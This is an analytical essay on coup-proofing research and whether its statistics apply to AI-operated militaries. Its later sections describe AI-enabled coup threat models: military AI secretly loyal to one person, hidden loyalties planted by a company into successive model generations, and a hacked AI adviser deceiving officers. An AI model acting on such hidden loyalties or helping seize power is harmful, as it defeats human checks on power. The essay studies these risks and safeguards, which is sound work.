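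The direction of the error therefore depends on whether leaders act when they are in danger or when they are safe.

### When leaders weaken their armies

The older view is that leaders adopt coup-proofing when the risk of a coup is high. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, attributes this view to many scholars, including Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, who built an index of coup risk. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, also treats counterbalancing, or setting up rival armed forces, as something vulnerable leaders do. This is plausible because a leader has little reason to pay for a second army if the first one is loyal.

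Coup-proofing can provoke a coup because officers can see it happening. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. In Uganda, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. Leaders who already fear a coup therefore have good reason to avoid coup-proofing measures that might provoke one.

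Sudduth models this as a game between a dictator and the officers who could remove him. In the first period the dictator chooses how severely to purge them, c, which is zero if he leaves them alone. The officers see his choice and either stage a coup at once, which succeeds with probability p₁, or wait. The purge takes time to work because dismissed officers still have friends in the army for a while. If the officers wait, their chance of success in the second period is p₂ / (1 + c). The numbers p₁ and p₂ can differ for reasons unrelated to the purge, such as a change in the economy.

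Whoever wins a coup gets a prize π, which is less than 1 because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. A coup now is worth p₁π to the officers. If they wait, the dictator will offer them just enough to make a later coup not worth the trouble, which is p₂π / (1 + c). They put up with the purge as long as

c ≤ p₂ / p₁ − 1

Suppose that the officers have a 20% chance of success today and would have a 50% chance later. The dictator can then raise c to 1.5, which reduces their later chance to 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. Their chance no longer changes over time, so they have no reason to strike first. If they instead have a 50% chance today and a 20% chance later, they strike immediately even if he does nothing, because their position can only get worse. In this model dictators purge when officers are temporarily weak, so purges become more likely as the threat of a coup falls.

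Sudduth argues that officers are weakest just after a successful coup, because everyone has seen that enough armed men support the new ruler, and anyone who might oppose him expects to act alone. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan by a coup in 1969 and a few months later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup in response, but it failed because most of the other officers did not join him.

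To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted removing or demoting an officer as a purge if the officer was popular enough to threaten the leader, opposed his policies, or was suspected of plotting. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or about one in ten.

In their first year, dictators who took power by coup had about one-third the odds of other dictators of losing power to a coup, and about three times the odds of purging the army. The difference in coup risk lasted about three years, and the difference in purges about six. Dictators who came to power in other ways faced the highest coup risk at the start, when they purged least. This is hard to reconcile with the older view that leaders purge when they most need protection.

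Sudduth also compared each country's coup risk with its own usual level, using a regression to predict every leader's chance of losing power to a coup in each year and subtracting the country's median. The odds of a purge were about 11% higher (95% range roughly 2% to 21%) in a year when the risk was one percentage point below the median. Leaders also purged more senior officers in these safer years. Countries with a higher median risk purged less too, the opposite of what the older view predicts.

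Sudduth's second article, *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (2017), extends her argument from purges to coup-proofing in general. It treats coup risk as a latent variable, which cannot be observed directly and is inferred from several imperfect indicators of how willing and able the army is to organise a coup. Leaders do less coup-proofing as this estimated risk rises, which Sudduth attributes to armies' ability to deter leaders from weakening them by threatening a coup. Her dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013), written under the name Koga, checks how well such an index fits and does the same for Belkin and Schofer's index. It also gives uncertainty ranges for the 1980 risk estimates.

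These results don't fully solve the problem they address. The predicted risk of a coup in a given year reflects what the leader did in earlier years. If purges work, a leader who purged five years ago has a low risk now and may purge again because nobody can stop him. Low risk would then be associated with purges partly because earlier purges lowered the risk. In Sudduth's data, leaders who had purged more often in the past were more likely to purge again, which is a sign of such a loop. This objection applies less to her evidence on new leaders, because someone who took power last month has had no time to reduce his risk of a coup.

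The evidence from failed coups is harder to interpret because both views can explain it. Dictators who had survived a coup attempt had about twice the odds of purging. The older view is that the attempt warned them of the danger, while Sudduth's is that its failure showed other officers that they were strong and gave them a chance to purge.

In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in November 2025, Kyzym (2024) argues that dictators increase counterbalancing after a failed coup. Kyzym tests this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that had a failed coup with the change in countries that did not. If the number of rival forces rose from 2.0 to 2.6 after failed coups and from 2.0 to 2.2 elsewhere over the same period (invented figures), the method would attribute an increase of 0.4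 to the failed coups. Kyzym finds a statistically significant but moderate effect, and supports it with accounts of Sierra Leone and Turkey.

Such an estimate is sound only if counterbalancing would have followed the same trend in both groups had the failed coups not happened. That is doubtful here, because the build-up of a rival force may have come first and provoked the army into the coup that failed. Comparing trends before the coups can reveal some of these cases, but not those in which officers learned of the leader's plan before it showed up in the data.

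Kyzym's result suggests that leaders adopt coup-proofing in response to coups, but it does not establish the direction of the bias. In the years after a failed coup, a country might be in more danger than usual because it is prone to coups, or in less danger because the plotters are in prison. Regressions would underestimate how well counterbalancing prevents coups in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

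### The dispute over counterbalancing

Findings on whether counterbalancing works are mixed. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected rival units to reduce soldiers' ability to organise a coup. He expected generous budgets to reduce their willingness, but also to leave them better equipped if they did act. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, summarise his results as showing that higher spending per soldier and larger armies were associated with fewer coup attempts. Powell's 2012 dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*, calls coup-proofing an effective strategy, and Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, repeats that counterbalancing undermines the ability to attempt a coup.

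*The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) examines whether dividing the military reduces the number of coup attempts or their chance of success. Böhmelt and Pilster took up the question because a then-recent study had found no evidence of either effect, contrary to what most scholars assumed.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) may reconcile some of these results. Using new data on states' security forces and sixteen case studies, De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and much less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) adds that a new guard or militia can provoke new attempts by causing resentment in the regular army.

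If De Bruin is right, counterbalancing can look harmful or protective depending on whether the researcher counts coup attempts or successful coups. For example, if it raised the yearly chance of an attempt from 2.5% to 3% and lowered an attempt's chance of success from 50% to 30%, a regression on attempts would show a higher risk, even though the yearly chance of a successful coup would fall from 1.25% to 0.9%. This would be a success for a government worried about losing power, but perhaps not for one worried about fighting in the capital.

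Measuring success among attempts has its own problem, because plotters choose whether to try, so rival units can change the success rate even if soldiers fight no differently. If the units deter the weakest plots, the remaining attempts come from stronger plotters and succeed more often, which hides some of the protection. If the units deter nobody and anger people into making more attempts, the extra attempts might be hasty ones that would have failed anyway.

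In a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of De Bruin's book, one of Gassebner's co-authors writes that his own research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He considers this consistent with De Bruin's findings, since the effect she claims is on whether coups succeed. He would have liked to see whether that effect holds under different measures of counterbalancing. This is a reasonable worry, because scholars disagree on how to measure coup-proofing. *Coup-proofing* (2024) responds to inconsistencies among existing indicators by combining several of them into one latent score, as Sudduth did for coup risk. The score covers 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, so it will not add many coups to the evidence.

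The effect of purges on coups is hard to judge without knowing when leaders purge. Bove and Rivera studied all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004 and found that purges were associated with more coups and elected legislatures with fewer. They conclude that rewards protect dictators better than punishments do. But if leaders purge when they are in danger, the danger could explain the extra coups, and purges might even prevent some. If Sudduth is right that leaders purge when they are safe, purges provoke more coups than the regression shows, because the leaders who purged were at lower risk to begin with. In Sudduth's data, the odds of losing power to a coup were about 1.5 times as high in years with a purge, but the 95% range of 0.8 to 2.9 is too wide to support either explanation.

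*Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* (Kim and Sudduth, 2021) finds that institutions such as legislatures reduce only the coups that replace the leader and keep the regime, because they give members of the regime another way to restrain a bad leader. These institutions don't help plotters who want to overthrow the regime and replace the whole ruling group. Kim and Sudduth calculate that the protection therefore applies to less than 38% of coup attempts.

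### The search for a natural experiment

An experiment that randomly assigned rival guards to presidents could show whether the guards prevent coups. Since nobody can run one, researchers look for natural experiments, in which something otherwise unrelated to coup risk changes a predictor, such as whether a president has a rival guard. A variable that provides such changes is called an instrument, and it must affect coups only through the predictor.

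Researchers have used rainfall and temperature as instruments for economic growth in studies of civil wars and coups. In a country that depends on farming, a drought reduces growth whether or not generals are planning a coup. Using weather this way is far better than comparing countries with slow and fast growth, but a drought can also raise food prices and set off protests, which might encourage a coup even if growth held up. The method also estimates only the effects of slumps caused by weather, in countries where weather has a large effect on growth.

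The link between slow growth and coups can run in both directions, because coups damage economies. *Coups and Economic Crises* (Bjørnskov 2022) studied more than 1,200 economic crises that began between 1950 and 2019 and found that successful coups, much more than failed ones, bring on crises. In a table of country-years, a coup in February and a recession in the following months fall in the same row, so a regression cannot show which came first. Using the previous year's growth helps, but less so in countries where coups come in clusters, since last year's slump may be the result of last year's coup. Slow growth was one of the few predictors to pass the extreme bounds analysis in both versions, and some of that consistency could come from this reverse effect.

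Chance sometimes decides whether a coup succeeds, so researchers can also compare countries where coups failed with countries where they succeeded. Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, compares economic growth in these two groups because countries with a failed attempt resemble countries with a successful one far more than they resemble countries with no attempt. He gets similar results when he matches countries on their characteristics and follows the same countries over time. This design can estimate how coups affect countries, but it can't explain why plotters attempt them, because every country in the comparison had an attempt.

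Most work on the causes of coups has no such design. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, finds that Western sanctions at first raise the chance of a coup by more than 4 percentage points, against a base rate of 2.5%, and that the effect diminishes over time. But governments impose sanctions on regimes that are already causing or suffering trouble, and that trouble may itself provoke a coup. Rabinowitz and Jargowsky (2018), in *Rethinking Coup Risk*, studied 44 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2000 and found what they describe as a robust correlation between governments favouring rural elites and lower coup risk. Favouring rural elites may make a government more secure, but a government that is already secure may also find it easier to favour them.

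How a government divides its army is especially hard to study with these methods, because hardly anything changes it except the government's own decision. A dictator might copy a similar regime's presidential guard for reasons that have little to do with his own officers. Such copying is still a doubtful instrument, because similar regimes face similar dangers, and a coup in a neighboring country can both alarm the dictator and encourage his colonels. The colonial power that first set up a country's army is also a doubtful instrument, because it left behind borders, courts and an officer corps, any of which can affect coups. Of the studies described here, Kyzym's has the most careful causal design on counterbalancing, but it estimates the effect of coups on counterbalancing, and a government choosing a safeguard needs to know the reverse.

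### Who would choose the safeguards on an AI force

A coefficient from a coup regression is the sum of a real effect and a selection bias. In the first pattern of the invented example, the effect is −0.7, the bias is about +1.0, and the estimated coefficient is +0.33. In the reversed pattern, the bias is about −1.1. Someone who applies a published coefficient to an AI force assumes that the sum stays the same, which requires that both parts stay the same or that their changes cancel exactly.

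The bias comes from who chooses the measure and why, and both would be different for AI. For example, a developer might sell only military AI that refuses orders to act against the legislature, because its home country's law requires this safeguard or because it fears for its reputation. Customers in stable democracies would probably accept the safeguard, while a ruler who planned to misuse the system would look for another supplier or pay to have the safeguard removed. Countries with the safeguard would then mostly be ones where coups were already unlikely, as happens when leaders adopt coup-proofing at times of low risk, and the safeguard would look more effective than it was.

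A procurement office might buy military AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, for reasons unrelated to coups, such as keeping prices down or protecting itself against a supplier's bankruptcy. Adoption would then depend less on coup risk, and a regression would estimate its effect on coups with less bias. Some bias would remain, because offices that can enforce competition between suppliers tend to exist in states where coups are rare. States with human armies also adopt some measures for reasons other than preventing coups. They set up military academies largely to make their officers more professional, and *Pitfalls of Professionalism*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, studies whether the academies affect coup risk as a side effect.

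A head of state who commands AI units directly is closest to the dictators in Sudduth's data, but Sudduth's explanation of their behaviour depends on officers who might retaliate. If AI units do not object to being reorganised, the leader can divide them during a crisis, and the pattern would move back towards the older view that leaders coup-proof when coups are likely. Human officers could still retaliate while AI units are replacing them. Because replacement weakens officers much as a purge does, leaders might automate when their officers are weak, which would also affect which states have AI forces first.

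The definition of success in the human data is a further difficulty. Leaders adopted the measures in these studies to protect themselves from their armies, and the regressions count a measure as successful when the leader stays in power. By that standard, an army of machines that obeyed only the president would be very well coup-proofed. Sudduth describes how repeated purges lead to a personalist dictatorship, in which nobody is left who can remove the ruler or hold him to account. The safeguards that Forethought wants must also restrain the leader, who may be the one staging the coup. Legislatures, courts or suppliers would have to impose them, possibly against his wishes. Estimates of how well presidential guards protect presidents are therefore weak evidence about whether such safeguards would work.

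Endogeneity is less of a problem for forecasting coups than for advising leaders on how to prevent them. If leaders create rival units when they feel endangered, a forecaster who sees a new presidential guard should raise the estimated risk of a coup, even if the guard itself lowers that risk, because its creation suggests that the leader fears one. The forecast remains useful as long as leaders keep creating such units for the same reasons. But when a procurement office splits a contract for AI systems to save money, the split isn't evidence that anyone fears a coup, and a model trained on presidential guards would wrongly raise its risk estimate.

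De Bruin's case studies are less vulnerable to these problems than the regressions. A researcher who can show that a particular guard unit fought the plotters does not need to know why the ruler created it, although the choice of cases can still mislead. However, the cases document human soldiers deciding to resist.

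## Which predictors depend on the officers being human?

A recession raises the risk of a coup only if it changes what officers expect to gain, lose or get away with. The coefficient on slow growth therefore reflects how people reacted to slow growth. Whether it would hold for an AI force depends on whether anyone in that force would react the same way.

### The plotter's calculation

Gassebner and colleagues take their picture of officers weighing gain against loss from the economist Gary Becker's work on crime. Their formula for the expected value of a coup is

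E(U) = pB + (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance of success, B the gain from it, and C the payoff from failure, which is negative. Set the value of staying loyal at zero and write L for the size of the loss, so that C = −L. The plotters then act when

p > L / (B + L)

If officers would lose as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one, they need a better than even chance of success to justify an attempt. If they would lose three times as much as they would gain, they need more than a 75% chance, and if they would lose only a quarter as much, they need more than 20%.

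No data set measures p, B or L directly, so a predictor's coefficient reflects both how much the predictor changes these quantities and how many officers are close enough to their threshold for the change to matter. Suppose that creating rival units cuts the plotters' chance of success from 50% to 40%. In 1,000 country-years, there are 25 in which officers would attempt a coup at a 50% chance, and in 15 of those they would still try at 40%. The risk of an attempt falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, and the coefficient on rival units is −0.52. If the officers were less afraid of prison, so that they would still try in 24 of the 25 cases, the coefficient would shrink to −0.04. The rival units reduce the chance of success by the same amount in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how the officers feel about risk.

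Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, uses a similar threshold to explain why about half of coups succeed. In this model, plotters strike as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of execution, so the success rate depends on their ratio of risk to reward and little on the regimes they attack. In the notation above, plotters who strike as soon as p reaches L / (B + L) will succeed about that often, so a rate near one half means that they weigh the gain and the loss about equally. Capozza argues that this is why the rate has hardly moved while attempts have become much rarer. Other causes could also keep the rate steady. But if Capozza is right, the fifty-fifty odds reflect human ambition and fear and would not apply to an AI force. A head of state who expected his machines to shield him from punishment might strike at much worse odds.

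B and L have no obvious meaning for the AI units themselves. A drone has no career to advance and no family to send into exile. An AI system could behave as though it had something to gain, but its training would determine what that was, and the behaviour of Bolivian colonels would not help predict it.

### When the decision-makers change

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas 1976) describes the general form of this problem. In statistical models of the time, higher inflation went with higher output and lower unemployment, and some economists concluded that a government could permanently raise employment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

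In Lucas's example, sellers see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They raise output a little, in case it is the former. For each point by which prices exceed what sellers expected, output rises by θβ, where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a real improvement in their own price, and

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The variance of individual prices around the general level is τ², and the variance of the general price level is σ². If the two are equal, θ is 0.5. If the government then lets the general price level vary so much that σ² rises to nine times τ², sellers learn to ignore most price rises, θ falls to 0.1, and their response falls to a fifth of what it was. Inflation that everyone expects has no effect on output. The old regression would therefore predict the effects of the new policy badly, even though it accurately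 described how sellers behaved before the change.

Lucas's general argument is that such equations summarise the best decisions people can make in their circumstances, and people decide differently when the circumstances change. A change of policy therefore changes the equation that analysts used to recommend it. He accepted that the models forecast well over short periods but objected to using them to compare policies.

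Lucas was describing the same people under a new policy, whereas an AI force replaces some of the people, which is a more serious problem for a coup regression. In the example, the government's conduct changes σ², but β depends on tastes and technology, which Lucas expected to be reasonably stable. An economist who knew β could therefore work out the new response. The counterparts of β in a coup model are how much officers want power and how much they fear execution. If human officers command autonomous weapons, those motives remain, so an analyst could in principle keep them and recalculate with a higher p. If a leader commands AI units directly, only the leader's own wishes and fears remain.

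The Lucas critique shows that coefficients can change but not by how much. Keynesian economists doubted that it explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and they tried to measure how far behaviour had shifted. Measuring the shift for coups would require coups in both human-run and AI-operated militaries.

### Battle, election or coordination game

Many predictors are supposed to affect p, the chance of success, so it matters what makes coups succeed. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, studies this using coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about coups in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises the three pictures he compares. If a coup is like a battle, the side with more military power wins, and if it is like an election, the side with more support wins. Singh prefers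 to see a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on a guess about them.

Suppose that an officer prefers the government. Being on the winning side is worth 3 to him if the government wins and 2 if the plotters win, and being on the losing side is worth 0. If he thinks that the rest of the army will join the plotters with probability q, then joining is worth 2q and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − q), so he joins when q is above 0.6. An officer who prefers the plotters, with the 2 and the 3 swapped, joins when q is above 0.4. Their opposite politics change the threshold by only 0.2, while a convincing radio announcement might raise q from almost 0 to almost 1.

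According to Australian Outlook's review, Singh's evidence includes the finding that senior officers' coups succeed more often than junior officers' and that the outcomes of successive coups are linked. The Soviet attempt of 1991 also fits Singh's account. It failed despite the support of the top commanders, which is hard to explain if coups are battles. Other cases fit less well. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 captured the state broadcaster and still lost. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the messages and confused the senior officers, until loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty defeated coordination there. She also suspects that a regime's popularity or illegitimacy may decide whether soldiers believe the plotters' message.

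Of the three pictures of a coup, the battle depends least on the officers being human. Machines that obey whoever controls them will fight, and the outcome will depend on their number, quality and position. Human coups are seldom fought this way. Singh's interviewees said that officers avoid putting their soldiers in needless danger or firing on fellow soldiers, which is one reason coups are rarely bloody. A commander who sends drones against other drones risks only equipment. Coups in an AI force could therefore become more like battles, and firepower, which does little to explain coups in the human data, could start to matter.

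Treating a coup as an election assumes that officers have preferences about which side to support. Developers might give a military AI system rules about whose orders to obey in a constitutional crisis. These rules would determine in advance which side every unit running the system would support. The plotters would have to win over that one system, or perhaps the people who wrote its rules.

A coordination game needs players who are unsure what the others will do and who suffer if they guess wrong. Singh describes plotters who summon the senior commanders, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. The trick depends on each general's fear of being the only one to speak up. A machine need not have that fear, but it may still have to work out who its lawful commander is. If it treats other units' conduct as evidence, a false report could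 mislead it, much as a false radio broadcast can mislead a captain. Forethought warns that AI systems will by default know less about the situation than people do and be easier to fool.

Singh's account may fit best when AI works in command posts and the troops are human. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers with access to advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over. The adviser serves the same purpose as the radio station, but it can also answer each officer's doubts individually.

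### Five predictors and what they stand for

In the extreme bounds analysis, slow growth and political unrest were fairly robust predictors, as were past coups in comparisons between countries, but counterbalancing and military size were not. The table gives the human mechanism behind each predictor and whether it would still operate in each kind of AI force. The last three columns are inferred from the mechanisms.

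| Predictor | Human mechanism | Autonomous weapons under human officers | Human leader over AI units | AI in command posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past coups | Officers have seen that plotters can organise and win | Survives | Mostly lost, though past coups may still indicate weak institutions | Survives, unless the system shapes what officers believe about each other |
| Slow growth | Plotters expect others to accept a new ruler | Survives | Weaker, because the leader needs fewer people's consent | Survives |
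| Counterbalancing | Rival units hinder secret planning, and some resist | Survives if rival officers control separate systems | Survives only if the units obey different people and run different software | Weaker if rival units rely on the same system |
| Military size | More soldiers can back a coup or resist one | Changes, because headcount no longer measures strength | Lost as a count of people | Mostly survives |
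| Political unrest | Officers infer that the ruler is weak and that others may desert him | Survives | Changes, because unrest may give the leader a pretext to seize more power | Survives, but depends on what the system reports |

A past coup matters to human officers because, according to Gassebner and colleagues, it shows that plotters can overcome the difficulty of acting together. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, says that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from countries where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. Officers in the first group have learned what a coup looks like and roughly what happens to the losers. A leader whose machines already obey him does not need them to learn from past coups.

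Slow growth and unrest are harder to judge because scholars disagree about how they affect coups. Gassebner and colleagues assume that plotters need to expect the population, or a significant part of the elite, to accept a new regime. In a post about an apparent coup attempt in Lesotho, Singh argues instead that the dynamics of coups are almost entirely internal to the military, and that citizens' views have very little influence on whether coups happen or succeed. If he is right, riots and recessions affect coups mainly by changing what officers conclude about each other, and this effect would disappear if AI replaced the officers.

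If Gassebner and colleagues are right, a leader commanding AI units would still have to consider the public, though probably less than a general does now. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, makes this argument in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because of widespread public dissatisfaction. With sufficiently powerful AI, he suggests, such a government might replace the people who refused to cooperate. Forethought adds that a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

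Apolte (2016) proposes a third mechanism for unrest, in which the dictator's allies may already want to abandon him but are stuck in a "loyalty trap" until a public revolt gives them a chance to escape. This requires several allies who could each desert. It would apply to the human officials around a leader with AI units, but their desertion would matter less if the units did not follow them.

Military size is already a poor measure. In Capozza's model, a group's weight comes from its arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra members add nothing. Official figures could also miss the relevant force entirely. Forethought describes a company or head of state using AI to design and manufacture weapons quickly and in secret, without the many workers who would normally notice.

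The predictors with the steadiest coefficients work largely through officers' beliefs about each other, and such beliefs may not exist in an AI force. Counterbalancing, whose coefficient was unsteady, works partly by separating armed units, which a government could also do with machines.

### The case for partial transfer

The main argument for transfer is that a human would usually still be behind the coup. A president who attempts one with AI units can still go to prison if he fails, so his decision still depends on p, B and L. The possible motives Forethought lists include personal ambition, ideology and the belief that not seizing power would lead to disaster, all of which are familiar from human coups.

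Opportunity may also matter whether the officers are human or AI. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear chance, and that safeguards could stop such chances from arising. Scholars expect counterbalancing to deter officers for the same reason. A president who needs three separately controlled forces to cooperate in seizing power should be less likely to succeed than one who needs only one, even if all three consist of robots.

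A leader might also be unsure whether his AI units would obey an order to join a coup. Forethought thinks armies are less likely to deploy systems trained specifically to take part in coups than systems whose training never covered coups and which might still obey such an order. Finding out which soldiers would join is a large part of plotting a human coup, and a leader would face a similar question about his AI units. An analyst could then expect anything that increases this uncertainty to reduce coup attempts, although the human data would not show by how much.

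Automation will also probably be incomplete for a long time. Forethought cites coups by very small forces, including one in Dahomey in 1967, when 60 troops deposed the president, and one in Ghana in 1981, carried out by ten soldiers. A plotter with a few hundred robots would still have to persuade the human majority of the army not to intervene, and Singh's coordination game would still apply to that majority.

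At most, these arguments support assuming that a predictor's effect has the same direction in an AI-operated military, not the same size. They are strongest when human officers command autonomous weapons, and they weaken as AI systems replace the people whose cooperation a coup plotter needs.

### The case against

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could remove coup plotters' need for human cooperation altogether. Their first concern is systems that are openly loyal to one person. They write that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power, and that soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that American military personnel are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, but that under current law it might be legal to program military robots simply to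 follow the commander-in-chief. All the coups in the data happened in armies whose soldiers could be reluctant to follow such orders, so a regression can't estimate what happens without that reluctance.

The most obvious objection is that armies and legislatures would not accept such systems. Forethought agrees that there will probably be pressure for military AI to follow the law, and that military AI would not automatically be loyal to leaders. But it worries that officials might deploy systems in a hurry during an emergency.

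This worry could also reverse the sign of another predictor, foreign threat. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that strong foreign threats make armies more loyal, because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat its enemy. If Forethought is right, a strong foreign threat could make a coup more likely by pushing a country to buy machines that obey one person. Both effects could occur at once in a part-human, part-AI army, but the human data contain only the first.

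Even a system that followed the law might not refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought points out that designers may train systems to follow the letter of the law, and that a leader with powerful AI advisers could then search for a loophole that human officers would never have taken seriously.

A company's chief executive could direct AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on until it reached military robots. The plotter would not need to be an officer or even live in the country. A country's coup risk would then depend on its supplier as well as on its own growth and history, and a poor autocracy and a rich democracy that bought from the same company would share the risk from that supplier.

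Forethought concedes that it would currently be very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. Auditors might also detect one by testing systems on a huge variety of inputs, studying their internal workings and inspecting their training data. This would be harder if the company had much better AI than the auditors or withheld access. Coup statistics cannot help settle this dispute, because it is about engineering and inspection.

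The last concern is that copies of one model could fail together. Suppose that five units guard a capital, that any one of them could stop a coup, and that each has a 10% chance of standing aside. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stand aside is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they run copies of the same model and respond in the same way to the same deception, the chance is one in ten. A researcher who measured counterbalancing by counting units would score both cases the same. Buying from several contractors might not solve this, because they could all be using the leading company's AI to design their products. Forethought adds that systems designed in a rush may reuse the same software and so share security holes.

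Running every unit on the same model could also protect a government. If that model reliably refuses to take part in a coup, plotters have no discontented battalion to recruit, whereas a large human army nearly always has one. Coup risk in an AI force might therefore be much lower or much higher than in a human army, depending on how the shared model is designed, and an average from human armies would be a poor estimate in either case.

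Variety among the AI systems would not fully protect against a coup. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder to stage if AI systems were as diverse as people, Davidson replied that it could be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In Singh's account, too, a minority wins because the majority stays passive. But human soldiers stay passive because they are unsure of each other, whereas the AI systems in Davidson's example would do so because somebody had made inaction their default. A predictor that works by making soldiers more or less sure of each other would therefore have no effect on these systems.

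### Is a coup attempt still the right thing to count?

An army can bring down a government without attempting a coup. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a disloyal army can either overthrow a dictator or decline to defend him against a popular uprising or a rebellion, and that the threat of a coup is not the main reason dictators fear competent armies. In Iran in February 1979, the commanders declared the army neutral and the shah's last government fell the same day. A data set of coup attempts does not include that kind of disloyalty.

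Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt leaves out refusing orders and standing aside. This omission matters more for an AI force, because its designers might deliberately build in both behaviors. Suppose AI units in one country refuse a president's order to close the legislature. In another country, AI units refuse a lawful order to defend an elected government from rebels, and the government falls. The definition would record no coup attempt in either country, although the safeguard worked in the first and led to the fall of the government it was supposed to protect in the second.

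A regression on coup attempts could therefore lead planners to choose the wrong safeguard. For example, a rule that makes AI units stop whenever they receive conflicting orders might cut the yearly risk of a coup attempt from 2% to 1% but raise the risk of units standing aside during a rebellion from 1% to 3%. The regression would show that the rule halved the risk of a coup attempt, even though the total risk rose from 3% to 4%.

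A takeover from outside is difficult to classify. By Powell and Thyne's definition, a foreign government that hijacked an army's drones and removed the president would not have staged a coup. Singh's definition, which Anderson quotes, requires an explicit action "involving some portion of the state military, police, or security forces" with intent to overthrow the government. The hijacked drones are arguably a portion of the state military, but only the hackers have the intent. Singh excludes mercenary attacks, which may be the closest human equivalent. The two lists of coups could easily differ on such an event, and researchers using them would then be estimating different things.

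Widening the definition of a coup to include self-coups has drawbacks. Singh's first case study is a Ghanaian ruler's self-coup of 1975, in which he purged officers and centralised power. Rabinowitz objects in The Strategy Bridge that nearly all autocrats do this and that counting purges as coups would make the category much less useful. Self-coups are also hard to date. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which he describes as a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and as widely considered authoritarian by 2020, with no single moment when it changed. A dataset that codes each year as 0 or 1 cannot represent such a change well.

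It would be better to record four outcomes separately: attempts by people in the state to seize power, refusals of lawful orders, failures to defend the government, and takeovers from outside. Each has different perpetrators, and a feature of the force that makes one less likely may make another more likely. Existing coup regressions estimate only the first, and only for armies where human officers had to agree to it.

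## Can statistics say anything about a kind of army never observed?

Suppose that an analyst takes the human coefficients to be exactly right, setting aside every doubt about rare events, selection and motives, and just wants to add AI forces to the equation. The usual way is to create a marker A, which is 1 if a country has an AI force and 0 if it doesn't, and fit

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + bx + cA + dAx

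Here x is one of the old predictors, such as whether the country has rival armed units, and a and b describe human armies as before. The coefficient c is the change in the log-odds when a country without rival units moves from a human army to an AI force. The last term is an interaction, so rival units change the log-odds by b in a human army and by b + d in an AI force.

A is 0 in every country-year on record, so the terms cA and dAx are 0 whatever c and d are, and all values of c and d fit the observed coups equally well. Most programs drop the columns for A and Ax or stop with an error.

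Invented numbers can illustrate how much this leaves uncertain. If a is −3.66 and b is −0.5, a human army's yearly risk is 2.5% without rival units and 1.5% with them.

| c | d | AI force without rival units | AI force with rival units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| +2 | 0 | 16% | 10% |
| −2 | 0 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 0 | +1 | 2.5% | 4% |

In the last row, rival units raise the risk of a coup. For any human country-year, all four models give the same probability, so another century of coups by human officers would not favour one model over another.

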